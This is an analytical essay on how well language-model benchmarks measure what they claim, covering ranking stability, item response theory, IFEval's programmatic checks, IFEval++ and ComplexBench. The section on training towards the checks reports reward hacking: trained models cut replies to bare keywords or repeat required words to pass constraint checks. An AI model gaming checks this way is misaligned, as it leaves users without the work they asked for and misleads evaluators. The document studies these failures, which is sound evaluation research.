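Hardt considers the shortage of graders an existential problem, because models are overtaking the people who evaluate them. LLM judges favor their own output, and statistical methods can correct for this bias with a small number of human labels. But when the new models are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction improves precision no more than doubling the number of labels would, so 200 human ratings could give at most the precision of 400.

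### Rankings of models on paraphrased questions

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether rankings of language models change when benchmark questions are reworded. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC-Challenge. They gave 34 models the original and reworded questions, keeping the answer options unchanged.

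Average accuracy was about 59 percent on the original questions and 54 percent on the reworded ones, though the two averages may cover slightly different sets of questions. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the reworded questions, five did about the same and one did better. The rankings hardly changed, with Kendall's *τ* between the original and reworded orders above 0.9 on every benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks overestimate absolute performance but may still be reasonable for comparing models.

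A *τ* above 0.9 is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models' average accuracy ranged from 24 to 87 percent, and rewording is unlikely to lift a model from the bottom to the top. The six weakest had nearly identical scores on each benchmark, as if they chose the same option every time. The five best were within four points of each other. Thirty-four models form 561 pairs, so reversing the order of just the top six would change only 15 pairs and leave *τ* at 0.95. Someone choosing between the leading models can therefore learn little from *τ*.

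Other experiments show the same limits. Replacing words with synonyms changed the model rankings more on AMEGA, where the models' scores are close together, than on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge, the stability of the ranking depended on how Hua and colleagues scored the answers.

Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked their paraphrases by hand. They infer that the meaning was intact because the first and last paraphrases produced the same average accuracy, but two equally faulty paraphrases would also produce that result. If some paraphrases did damage the questions, the drop in accuracy overstates the models' weakness, but the ranking result would be largely unaffected. The ranking is therefore more reliable, at least for models that are far apart. However, it doesn't show how much individual answers changed. When the wording varied, the average model gave more than one answer to between 15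 and 30 percent of the questions.

### Abilities and the demands of a question

A stable ranking might still order models by the wrong thing. Researchers can investigate this by looking at which models get which questions right. *Item response theory*, which comes from psychological testing, treats each correct answer as a matter of probability. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each language model has one ability θ and each question one difficulty *b*:

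P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. A program estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed answers. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses these estimates to give each model only the most informative questions, so fewer are needed.

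The Rasch model can't expose a bad ranking, however. Truong and colleagues found that its ability estimates put models in the same order as their average scores on the same test. Finding out whether a benchmark mixes several abilities requires a formula that allows for more than one:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂ measure how strongly the question depends on each, and *b* is the question's overall difficulty. For multiple-choice questions, researchers often add a chance *c* of guessing correctly, which changes the probability to c + (1 − c)P.

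Suppose θ₁ is the ability to keep to length limits and θ₂ is the ability to write well. In this invented example, model A has θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0, and model B has θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 2. A program grades a "length item" only by counting the words, so *a*₁ = 1, *a*₂ = 0 and *b* = 0. An editor grades an "editorial item" by deciding whether the post carries out the whole brief, so *a*₁ = 0.5, *a*₂ = 1 and *b* = 1. On an editorial item, model A's total is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 0 − 1 = 0, which gives it a 50 percent chance of success. Model B's total is 1, for a 73 percent chance.

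| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One length item | 88% | 50% |
| One editorial item | 50% | 73% |
| Benchmark of 80 length items and 20 editorial items | 80% | 55% |
| Benchmark of 20 length items and 80 editorial items | 58% | 68% |
| The 80/20 benchmark with *b* raised by 0.5 on every item | 73% | 43% |

The mix of items determines which model ranks first, and each benchmark would reproduce its own ranking year after year. In the last row, which resembles the paraphrase experiment, making every item harder lowers both scores but doesn't change the ranking, whether or not the benchmark has the right mix.

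With real data, nobody knows the abilities in advance. The program estimates them, and researchers name each one after looking at the questions that depend on it, so the names are interpretations. The estimates also need a lot of data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) fitted two abilities to each of 15 small benchmarks and reported that the estimates for 14 of them had not converged. Some of these failures may be harmless, because separate runs of the fitting procedure can swap two abilities or reverse their signs.

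### Model size and the scores on 19 tasks

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Othniel Kearns, applies a related method to a much larger dataset. It covers 4,395 models from a public leaderboard, with sizes from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores come from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes counting objects, following shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. Kearns analyzed each model's average score on each task with a latent factor model:

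task scores = loadings × abilities + error.

A loading measures how strongly a task depends on an ability, as *a*₁ and *a*₂ do for a single question. The error term accounts for effects specific to individual tasks, such as that of a confusing format.

Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks. Kearns fitted five factors to represent underlying abilities, and one of them explained 72 percent of the variation the five accounted for. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar dominant factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that it is a stand-in for model size, which alone explained 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor.

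Kearns then built an alternative in which model size influences the abilities, and an S-shaped curve, like the one in item response theory, connects the abilities to the scores. No single factor dominated this version, and the three largest explained 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variation. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, with reasoning and semantic intuition, and with keeping track of several steps.

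The thesis's own results suggest a different explanation, that the S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor and adding size made little difference. A version with the curve but no information about size produced almost the same factors, explaining 41, 37 and 14 percent. One of the new factors was also more closely related to size than the old dominant factor was. A factor can be related to size without being spurious. Larger models may do better on most tasks because they are more capable, in which case size is a cause of the ability and not a confound.

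Kearns also tested prediction, which matters to anyone who uses a benchmark without settling what it measures. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the models in the bottom 80 percent on the left-out task to fit how those abilities related to it, and predicted the scores of the top 20 percent.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error on the top 20 percent |
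|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.16 |
| An existing method that also extracts abilities from scores | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 |

The errors are on a transformed scale, so only their relative sizes matter. The gap between Kearns's model and the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from one task. Both methods did much better than size alone, which supports the idea that scores on some tasks can predict scores on others, even if it remains uncertain which abilities the scores reflect.

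All 19 tasks were multiple choice, though, and the leaderboard scored them by comparing the probabilities of the option letters. Some of what the tasks share may be the ability to handle that format, just as measuring both hunger and thirst with an activity wheel linked the two in the animal study that Campbell and Fiske discussed. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) tries to predict performance across more varied tasks. In one test, it used results from eight tasks, including reading comprehension and organic chemistry, to estimate a model's performance on others, such as programming and medical questions. When there were few tasks and items to learn from, a one-ability formula often predicted better than a basic version with several abilities, so the formula that describes a benchmark most fully isn't always the most useful.

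### Safety benchmarks that depend on reasoning

In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 applied the formula with several abilities to individual questions. Its *BenchMIRT* used 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of general reasoning and ten from a safety suite. Without being given the labels "reasoning" and "safety", the program found two main dimensions that matched them, and repeated analyses found the same two.

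Most benchmarks depended on the dimension their names suggest. But scores on BBQ, a benchmark in the safety suite that tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, followed general reasoning much more closely than safety. One BBQ question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before its assumptions about age matter. A low score may therefore partly reflect poor reasoning.

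Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, were also more closely related to reasoning than to safety. Models with stronger reasoning scored lower, because the benchmark gives higher scores to models that refuse or fail to provide the knowledge. A ranking by WMDP score can therefore put a weak model above a strong one because the weak model knows less. That order is right if the construct is the absence of dangerous knowledge, but it is confounded if the construct is the willingness to withhold it. The ranking could have this confound and still be perfectly stable under paraphrase.

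A single benchmark can also mix different demands. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests and harmless ones that check whether a model refuses too often. The harmful requests were more closely related to the safety dimension, and the harmless ones to reasoning. In HarmBench, requests such as writing a phishing email depended on safety much more than requests for copyrighted song lyrics did. A developer can therefore raise a model's HarmBench ranking by improving how it handles copyright, with little change in what the other questions measure.

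Ai2 notes that such findings don't necessarily mean the benchmarks are flawed. But they don't establish that the safety dimension measures safety, because a general tendency to refuse would also raise scores on many tests of harmful requests. Finding two dimensions is also unsurprising, since Ai2 chose two kinds of benchmarks. The repeated analyses show that the result is reliable, but interpreting the dimensions requires evidence from outside the 16 benchmarks, such as how the models respond to real users.

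### Correct rankings and acceptable models

The argument for rankings assumes that the order is correct, which depends on what the benchmark measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, observes that people who use a score to rank one lab above another take it to describe a hidden property, such as reasoning or safety. In the earlier example of the sleep prompt, a word counter consistently ranked a model that repeated paragraphs above one that wrote proper posts. Agreement between benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the mistake if they had all counted words.

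An evaluator can avoid defining the construct by choosing an outcome for the ranking to predict. If models that rank higher on writing prompts also produce blog posts that need fewer corrections, the ranking is useful to people who use the models for blog posts, whatever it measures. But someone has to count the corrections, and check again when developers start training on similar prompts. Results on other datasets gave ImageNet's rankings this kind of support, whereas for most rankings of language models on ill-defined tasks, the only support is agreement with other benchmarks.

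Even a correct ranking is not enough for many decisions. The top two models in the study by Lunardi and colleagues each answered about a quarter of the questions wrong on RACE, a set of reading tests for school students. A school that needed 95 percent accuracy should have rejected both, but couldn't have known that from the ranking alone. If every model had scored 25 points higher, the ranking would have been the same, and the school might have accepted several of them. Regulators who classify models by risk have the same problem, because the safest of ten models may still be dangerous. These decisions depend on absolute scores, which carry over poorly from one dataset to another.

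## Whether instruction-following scores measure instruction following

Developers often sum up how well a model follows instructions in one absolute score, its result on IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this benchmark. (Its lead author is Jeffrey Zhou, who did the work at Google, not Yi Zhou of IBM, who wrote with Shbita.) GPT-5 scores about 96 percent. Whether this means it fails to do what people ask about one time in 25 depends on what counts as a pass.

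### What IFEval checks

Each of IFEval's 541 prompts asks for a piece of text and adds one or more constraints from a list of 25 types. These include limits on the number of words or sentences, required and forbidden words, a required language, capital letters only, a set number of bullet points and JSON output. The sleep prompt is close to a real IFEval item about how to get a good night's sleep.

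Zhou and colleagues wrote the prompts by attaching one to three random constraints to simple requests such as "write an essay". They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked every prompt by hand. They varied the phrasing to help distinguish models that could follow an instruction from models that could follow only one wording of it.

A short program checks each constraint. Under *strict* scoring, it checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Under *loose* scoring, it also checks versions made by removing the bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. The reply passes if any of the eight versions does. A reply can then pass despite an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but a reply that breaks a word limit can also pass, because deleting a line shortens it.

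Evaluators average IFEval results by prompt or by instruction. A model that meets two of a prompt's three constraints gets no credit at the prompt level but two-thirds credit at the instruction level. GPT-4's strict score in 2023 was 76.9 percent at the prompt level and 83.6 percent at the instruction level, so two published IFEval scores can differ by several points only because of the averaging.

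Zhou and Shbita reproduce an item that shows what the programs leave out. The prompt asks for a story from a man's perspective that includes some conversation, and adds: "Avoid using the letter i more than twice." The whole test is

pass if (number of i's in the reply) < 3.

The check does not test for a story, a man or a conversation. The one-letter reply "A" passes because it contains no i. A lively 300-word story with three i's fails, although most readers would find it much closer to what the prompt requested. Since i is one of the most common letters in English, nearly any natural attempt at the story will fail, and the easiest way to pass is to ignore most of the prompt.

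### The same reply to every prompt

Zhou and Shbita also scored a hypothetical model that gives the same reply, such as "AAA", to every prompt. It got 17.55 on IFEval. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that was not trained to follow instructions, has a score of 19.72 on a public leaderboard.

The list of constraint types suggests that "AAA" earns points because it contains no commas or forbidden words and stays below nearly every upper limit on words, sentences or particular letters. It fails whenever a prompt requires something to be present, such as 400 words, a title or a postscript.

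The test shows that the bottom of the scale is not zero. A score near 20 is no evidence that a model follows instructions at all, and GPT-2's two-point lead over "AAA" means very little. The test is much less informative about high scores. No fixed reply can satisfy both a prompt that allows only Korean and one that requires English in capital letters, so a model that passes 95 percent of the prompts is almost certainly responding to the constraints. Rescaling the scores so that "AAA" gets zero makes the difference clear:

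adjusted score = (score − 17.55) / (100 − 17.55).

If all the scores use the same averaging, the adjustment lowers a score of 58.0 to 49.1 but a score of 95.9 only to 95.0. It can't measure how often a strong model meets the constraints but does the rest of the task badly.

Replacing the programs with an LLM judge doesn't automatically help. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which a "null model" that always gave the same irrelevant reply reached top scores on three judge-scored benchmarks, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. The paper uses IFEval to avoid such failures. A fixed reply that earns 17.55 is a less serious failure than one that reaches top scores.

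### A narrower claim

IFEval's defenders can reply that it was meant to test only constraints that a program can verify. Zhou and colleagues restrict it to instructions "amenable to objective verification of compliance", noting that the standard for a request such as "write with a funny tone" is unclear. If the construct is compliance with checkable constraints, the reply "A" to the story prompt should pass, because it complies with the one constraint in question.

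This is a good defense of the programs, but the paper also presents IFEval as a way to evaluate "the instruction following ability of LLMs" and calls the approach unbiased. One of its sample prompts asks for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request first. The program checks only the repetition. Someone who takes the score as a measure of general instruction following is interpreting it much as the paper presents it.

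Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, defend the narrow approach differently. They acknowledge that IFEval doesn't assess the task itself, but argue that meeting the constraints is necessary for following the whole prompt. That is right, and it makes the evidence lopsided. A failed check is good evidence that the model didn't do what the prompt asked, whereas a passed check shows only that it met one of the conditions. If the programs and prompts are correct, then

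share of prompts fully followed ≤ prompt-level score.

On this view, an IFEval score is an upper bound on how well a model follows instructions. The model's actual performance is lower to the extent that it fails at the parts of the instructions that IFEval's programs don't check.

Some of the programs and prompts contain errors. Dong and colleagues list revisions to 49 of the 541 items. Most of the faults are small, such as a prompt that doesn't say a reply in capital letters must also be in English. But in five items, the prompt contradicts the program. One prompt asks for the letter o at least six times, while the program passes only replies with fewer than six. In six other items, the constraints can't all be met, as when a model must repeat a request that contains commas without using any commas. A model that obeyed every prompt as far as possible would fail these 11 items and score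 at most 98.0 percent. Small differences between the top models on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one follows instructions better than another.

### Training towards the checks

A program that scores replies can also supply the reward in training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several replies to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. IFEval's programs are convenient for this because they are public and quick to run.

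IFEval has no training set, but developers have made their own. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes about 15,000 IFEval-formatted examples that Ai2 created for its Tülu models using the benchmark's verifiable rules. According to *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B describes synthetic prompts with constraints from IFEval's list. These models were trained on the same types of constraint that IFEval tests, though not necessarily on the test prompts. This is legitimate, but it makes performance on those 25 types a poor guide to performance on all the others that people might use.

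Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to measure the difference. It adds 58 new types of constraint to 300 prompts from real chatbot conversations that the researchers had kept out of public releases. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every *N*th word to be in French. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored below 50 percent on IFBench. Many models, including some with only 2 billion parameters, already scored above 80 percent on IFEval.

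Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores alone doesn't establish this, because the researchers also chose challenging constraints for IFBench. Keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas, even for a writer who has practiced neither. A cleaner comparison would use new constraints that people find about as hard as the old ones.

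*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports training a Tülu model on 29 additional types of constraint, called IFTrain, together with between 5 and 25 of IFEval's own types. Including all of IFEval's types gave the best IFEval score, but the number included had less effect on the IFBench score. In another experiment, a model trained on IFEval's types with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, did worse than a model trained on the test's range. If the model had fully learned what "at most *N* sentences" means, its performance should have depended less on the values of *N* used in training.

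There is also evidence that such training helps models meet unfamiliar constraints. *VerIF* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on five broad kinds of constraint improved results on most of IFEval's constraint types, including some that the training didn't cover. Pyatkin and colleagues' own Tülu model improved greatly on IFBench without training on any of its 58 constraints. It is less clear that such training makes models better at following instructions as a whole.

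Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *LIFT* by training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain and testing it on two further benchmarks that use an LLM judge, ComplexBench and AdvancedIF. AdvancedIF grades replies with rubrics written by experts. The table shows their results beside those for Tülu. AlpacaEval 2 consists of general requests, also graded by a judge.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B, before and after training | Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training |
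|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 → 92.2 | 71.2 → 76.4 |
| IFBench | 25.5 → 44.6 | 27.0 → 43.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 → 21.3 | – |
| AdvancedIF | – | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| ComplexBench | – | 32.4 → 31.6 |

Both models gained 16 points or more on IFBench, but neither improved on the benchmarks that consider the whole reply. The declines on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are small enough to be due to chance. The decline on AlpacaEval is harder to dismiss, and the replies themselves are stronger evidence of a problem. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, the median reply to a set of validation prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward reached its maximum. Some replies contained only the required words.

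Pyatkin and colleagues show a real trained model doing something similar to answering the story prompt with "A". Its prompt asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and also requires at least 972 words and several unrelated keywords, such as "shoulder" and "interview". The model's reply repeats the keywords in bold over and over.

The most extreme result comes from a Qwen2.5-7B model that had not previously been trained as an assistant. After training on checkable constraints, it scored 53.7 percent on IFBench, higher than Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and solved 15.3 percent of GSM8K's grade-school math problems. These low scores are unsurprising for a model not trained for conversation, but they show that a model can score high on IFBench and still be almost useless to someone who wants an instruction carried out.

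Commercial developers combine many rewards, so their models are unlikely to collapse in this way. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for general quality, Tülu kept most of its AlpacaEval score, at 31.6, and reached 86.1 on IFEval, but scored only 30 on IFBench. Goldstein and colleagues instead rewarded the model for including specified content. Replies no longer shrank, and scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench rose slightly, but IFEval and IFBench improved by only about a point each. In both experiments, much of the gain on checkable constraints disappeared once the reward also covered the rest of the task.

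IFEval now leaves little room to distinguish strong models. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports instruction-level scores of 94.0 percent for Qwen3-235B, 93.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The IFBench scores from 2025 are too old to describe today's models, but in October 2026 Goldstein and colleagues tested newer models on LIFT-Bench, a related benchmark of their own. Models write a document on a given topic, and the score covers content as well as form.

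| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 81% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 65% |

All four models had more trouble with constraints on the whole document, the kind that IFEval and IFBench use, even though those prompts contained far fewer constraints. The change also moved GPT-5.5 from first to fifth among nine models. Part of the score comes from a judge model that agreed only moderately with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the results make it hard to believe that models fail only one instruction in 20, as one might conclude from their IFEval scores.

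### Constraints that get in the way of the task

IFEval doesn't score the task itself, so it can't detect when a model meets a constraint but does the task worse as a result. Qi and colleagues tested for this in January 2026 using mathematics, programming and question-answering problems, whose answers can be checked.

They first gave each of 21 models the plain problems and kept the ones it solved. From each successful reply, they then derived five constraints that the reply already met, concerning its length, keywords, style, method and structure. If a model had solved a problem with two equations in 80 words, for instance, the new prompt might ask for two equations and 80 words. A manual check of 200 constraints found that 195 matched the original reply. The model then tried the problem again with the constraints added, and its score was

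SustainScore = problems solved again / problems solved the first time.

Every model had shown that it could solve the problem in the required way, so an ideal one would score 100 percent.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Questions needing several facts | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% |
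| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5% | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% |

The four IFEval scores are within 4 points of each other, but the scores for code differ by more than 50. A developer choosing a model to write programs to a detailed specification would learn almost nothing about this difference from IFEval.

Another experiment measured the two abilities separately. Eight models had to solve mathematics problems while including 1 to 16 required keywords. On average, they met more than 94 percent of the keyword constraints but solved only about 84 percent of the problems they had solved before. A keyword checker would have counted many of the wrong answers as successes.

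The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. As a control, Qi and colleagues paraphrased the mathematics problems to make them as long as the constrained versions, without adding constraints. The six models in this test kept an average of 94.6 percent of their successes with the longer paraphrases and 89.4 percent with the constraints. Qi and colleagues describe the loss from paraphrasing as negligible, but it is about half the loss with constraints, and may reflect sensitivity to wording or errors in the paraphrases. They ran this control only in mathematics, where the losses were smallest.

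SustainScore also can't measure improvements, because it leaves out problems that a model failed at first, even if the model would have solved them with the constraints. Any change to the prompt will turn some borderline answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and SustainScore counts only the first kind. Some of the failures were correct solutions in the wrong format, such as an answer without its unit. Testing all the problems with the constraints would show how much accuracy falls overall.

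### Ten versions of each prompt

Passing a check once doesn't show that a model will pass it when the user puts the request a little differently. Dong and colleagues built IFEval++ in December 2025 to test this. Each of its 541 cases contains an original IFEval prompt and nine *cousin prompts*, which have similar intent but differ in some detail. The sleep prompt is their own example, and it shows the three ways in which a language model altered the prompts:

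- *Rephrasing* keeps the requirements and changes the words, so the prompt asks for a "blog-style article" of at least 400 words.
- *Adding a distractor* attaches another requirement, such as a blank line between paragraphs. The program ignores it and still checks only the 400 words.
- *Reconfiguring* changes the requirement or the task, so the post must have "around 450 words".

There are three cousins of each kind. A case counts as a success only if the model passes every prompt in it:

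reliable@k = cases in which all k prompts pass / all cases.

With only the original prompt, *k* is 1 and the measure is ordinary accuracy. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, of which GPT-5 did best and Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, did worst.

| Prompts the model must pass | GPT-5 | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 58.0% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% | 41.4% |
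| Original and three with distractors | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Original and three reconfigured | 88.7% | 34.2% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 22.2% |

The paper's most quoted figure is a drop of up to 61.8 percent. It is the relative difference between the first and last rows for Qwen3-0.6B:

(58.0 − 22.2) / 58.0 ≈ 0.62.

In percentage points, the drop is 35.8. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 17.5 points, or 18.3 percent after rounding in the source.

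Much of this drop comes from requiring ten passes in a row. Suppose that a model passes every prompt with probability 0.959, whatever its wording, and that the results are independent. It will pass all ten with probability

0.959¹⁰ ≈ 0.66.

Suppose a model has a 95.9 percent chance of passing each of ten versions of a prompt, and its failures are independent. It would pass all ten versions in about 66 percent of cases, which is its reliable@10, even though none of the cousin prompts was harder than the original. GPT-5 scored higher, at 78.4 percent, because its failures were concentrated in certain cases. If a model failed the same 4.1 percent of cases under every version, its score would not drop. GPT-5's result is compatible with an unchanged average accuracy of 95.9 percent across the ten versions. Qwen3-0.6B's result is also compatible with unchanged average accuracy, though independent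 failures would give it a reliable@10 of less than 1 percent.

Scores for pairs of prompts better show the effect of a single change. GPT-5 passed both the original prompt and one rephrasing in 93.3 percent of cases, and passed the original but failed the rephrasing in 2.6 percent. The latter figure was 2.9 percent for a single distractor and 2.2 percent for a single reconfiguration. For Qwen3-0.6B, the three figures were between 10.5 and 12.0 percent. They don't count cases in which a model failed the original but passed the new version.

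Dong and colleagues also ran the original prompt ten times on four models, which shows how far a score can fall even when the prompt doesn't change.

| Model | One run | Ten runs of the same prompt, all passed | Ten different versions, all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

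For the three Qwen models, scores fell more than half as much across repeats of the same prompt as across ten versions of it. For Llama-3.3-70B, they fell less than a third as much. The comparison is rough because tokens were chosen partly at random in the repeated runs, whereas the runs on the ten versions always used the most probable next token. But all four models did clearly worse on different versions than on repeats, so the changes to the prompts probably matter too.

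Some of that sensitivity is hard to justify. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make the model fail many prompts, even though any reply that meets the first limit also meets the second.

Reliable@10 also measures something that ordinary accuracy doesn't. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th when it had to pass all ten. Which ranking matters depends on the use. Someone who types one request and reads the reply cares about average accuracy over the ways they might phrase it. A company that runs thousands of slightly different prompts without supervision may care more about how often the model succeeds on every variant in a group.

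The 61.8 percent figure compares two different measures for the lowest-scoring of 46 models, and six of the nine cousin prompts added or changed a requirement or changed the task. Zhou and Shbita misread the figure as a drop in IFEval scores when prompts are reformulated, and give reordering instructions and rephrasing constraints as examples. IFEval++ has no separate reordering condition, and Dong and colleagues regard reordering as a special case of rephrasing. The evidence on reordering comes from other experiments, such as the one by Zeng and colleagues on constraint order.

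Rephrasing lowered scores the least of the three changes when a model had to pass the original prompt and all three cousins. The relative drop was 28.6 percent for Qwen3-0.6B and 5.7 percent for GPT-5. These figures still include the effect of requiring four passes, but they are better estimates than 61.8 percent of how much wording alone matters on IFEval.

Faulty cousin prompts could account for some of the failures. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the scoring program's code and had it screen every prompt. In a test, it caught all but three of 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, but accidental flaws may be harder to spot. They also point out that GPT-5 passed all ten versions in 78.4 percent of cases, which it could not have done if many of the prompts were impossible. In the other 21.6 percent, either the model or a faulty prompt could have caused the failure.

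Developers can train towards IFEval++ as well. When Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on additional cousins of IFEval's prompts, the model's reliable@10 rose from 34.8 percent to more than 45 percent, while training on general instructions lowered it slightly. They removed only exact copies of the test prompts, so close variants could remain in the training data.

Using more versions of a prompt doesn't make the checks more demanding either. The programs still check only the constraints, not the distractors. The one-letter reply "A" to the story prompt would pass any faithful rephrasing, any version with a distractor, and any version with a different maximum number of i's. Passing all ten versions would therefore show only that the reply reliably avoids the letter i.

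## Whether answers without one correct form can be scored reliably

A program that counts the letter i can't tell whether a reply is a story, so a person or a language model has to read it. Two readers may disagree about the same story, and an LLM judge may grade it differently on a second run. Researchers have proposed splitting quality into narrow criteria that readers are more likely to agree on, leaving the grading to an LLM judge, and reporting the disagreement instead of a single score. An evaluator can combine these proposals, and several benchmarks already combine the first two by having an LLM judge answer questions about separate criteria.

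### Breaking an instruction into questions

ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions, each with its own list of yes-or-no scoring questions. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, wrote the 5,306 questions by hand, an average of 4.6 per instruction. Some concern a single constraint, such as the length or tone of the reply, and others concern how the instruction combines its constraints. One instruction asks for a description of a painting in English if the painting contains an animal, and in Chinese if it doesn't. The *Mona Lisa* contains no animal, so a model that describes it in English has followed the wrong branch of the instruction, even if the description is good.

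The scoring takes this structure into account. If a model takes the wrong branch, it also fails every question about what it should have done on the right one. If it fails a task in a sequence, it fails the questions about the tasks that follow. With yes as 1 and no as 0,

counted result = own result × results of all the questions it depends on.

The final score is the share of questions that still count as yes.

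The item about four classical Chinese novels shows why the dependency rule matters. It tells the model to discuss the novels if the user asks about ancient Chinese classics, and to reply "I am still learning about this question" if the user asks about other books. If the six scoring questions were independent, a model that wrongly gave the stock reply might earn two points, because the reply contains no contradictions or factual errors. Under the dependency rule it earns nothing, because it failed to recognize the topic and the other five questions depend on that. The rule prevents the kind of undeserved credit that the response "AAA" receives on IFEval.

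But as Zhou and Shbita point out, the zero is hard to interpret. The model may not know that the novels are ancient classics, in which case it followed the instruction correctly based on a false belief. Or it may know this and have ignored the condition. If the construct is instruction following, ignorance of Chinese literature is a confound. An evaluator could check for it by asking the model, in a separate conversation, whether the four novels are ancient Chinese classics.

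Wen and colleagues found another confound in their own items. When an instruction had two branches, their annotators had made the first one correct about 70 percent of the time, so a model could have done well by always taking the first branch. They rewrote the conditions to make each position correct equally often. They also grouped instructions that differed only in the condition, for instance by replacing the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse, and gave credit only if the model answered every instruction in the group correctly. With nested conditions, GPT-4 succeeded on 14.9 percent of the groups. Requiring a whole group to be correct lowers any score, but a model that picks branches regardless of the condition can't pass this test.

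### How well the questions match human judgment

To check the scoring, Wen and colleagues had human raters judge replies from five models to 200 of the instructions. The raters answered the scoring questions themselves and compared pairs of whole replies, choosing the better one or calling a tie. The table shows how often they agreed with ComplexBench's automatic method and with the alternative, an automatic judge that gave each reply a single score from 1 to 10.

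| What people judged | ComplexBench's method | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that a fixed rule can settle | 95.4% | 62.0% |
| Open-ended questions | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| All questions | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| Which of two replies is better | 61.4% | 51.2% |

Part of the advantage comes from using a program to check matters such as length and keywords, with the judge only finding the relevant part of the reply. When the judge answered these questions without the program, agreement fell to 82.0 percent. The dependency rule also helped. Without it, agreement on pairs was only 57.4 percent.

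The 87.8 percent agreement should be judged against a high baseline. GPT-4's replies satisfied 80 percent of the benchmark's questions, so a judge that always answered yes would probably agree with people about those replies roughly 80 percent of the time.

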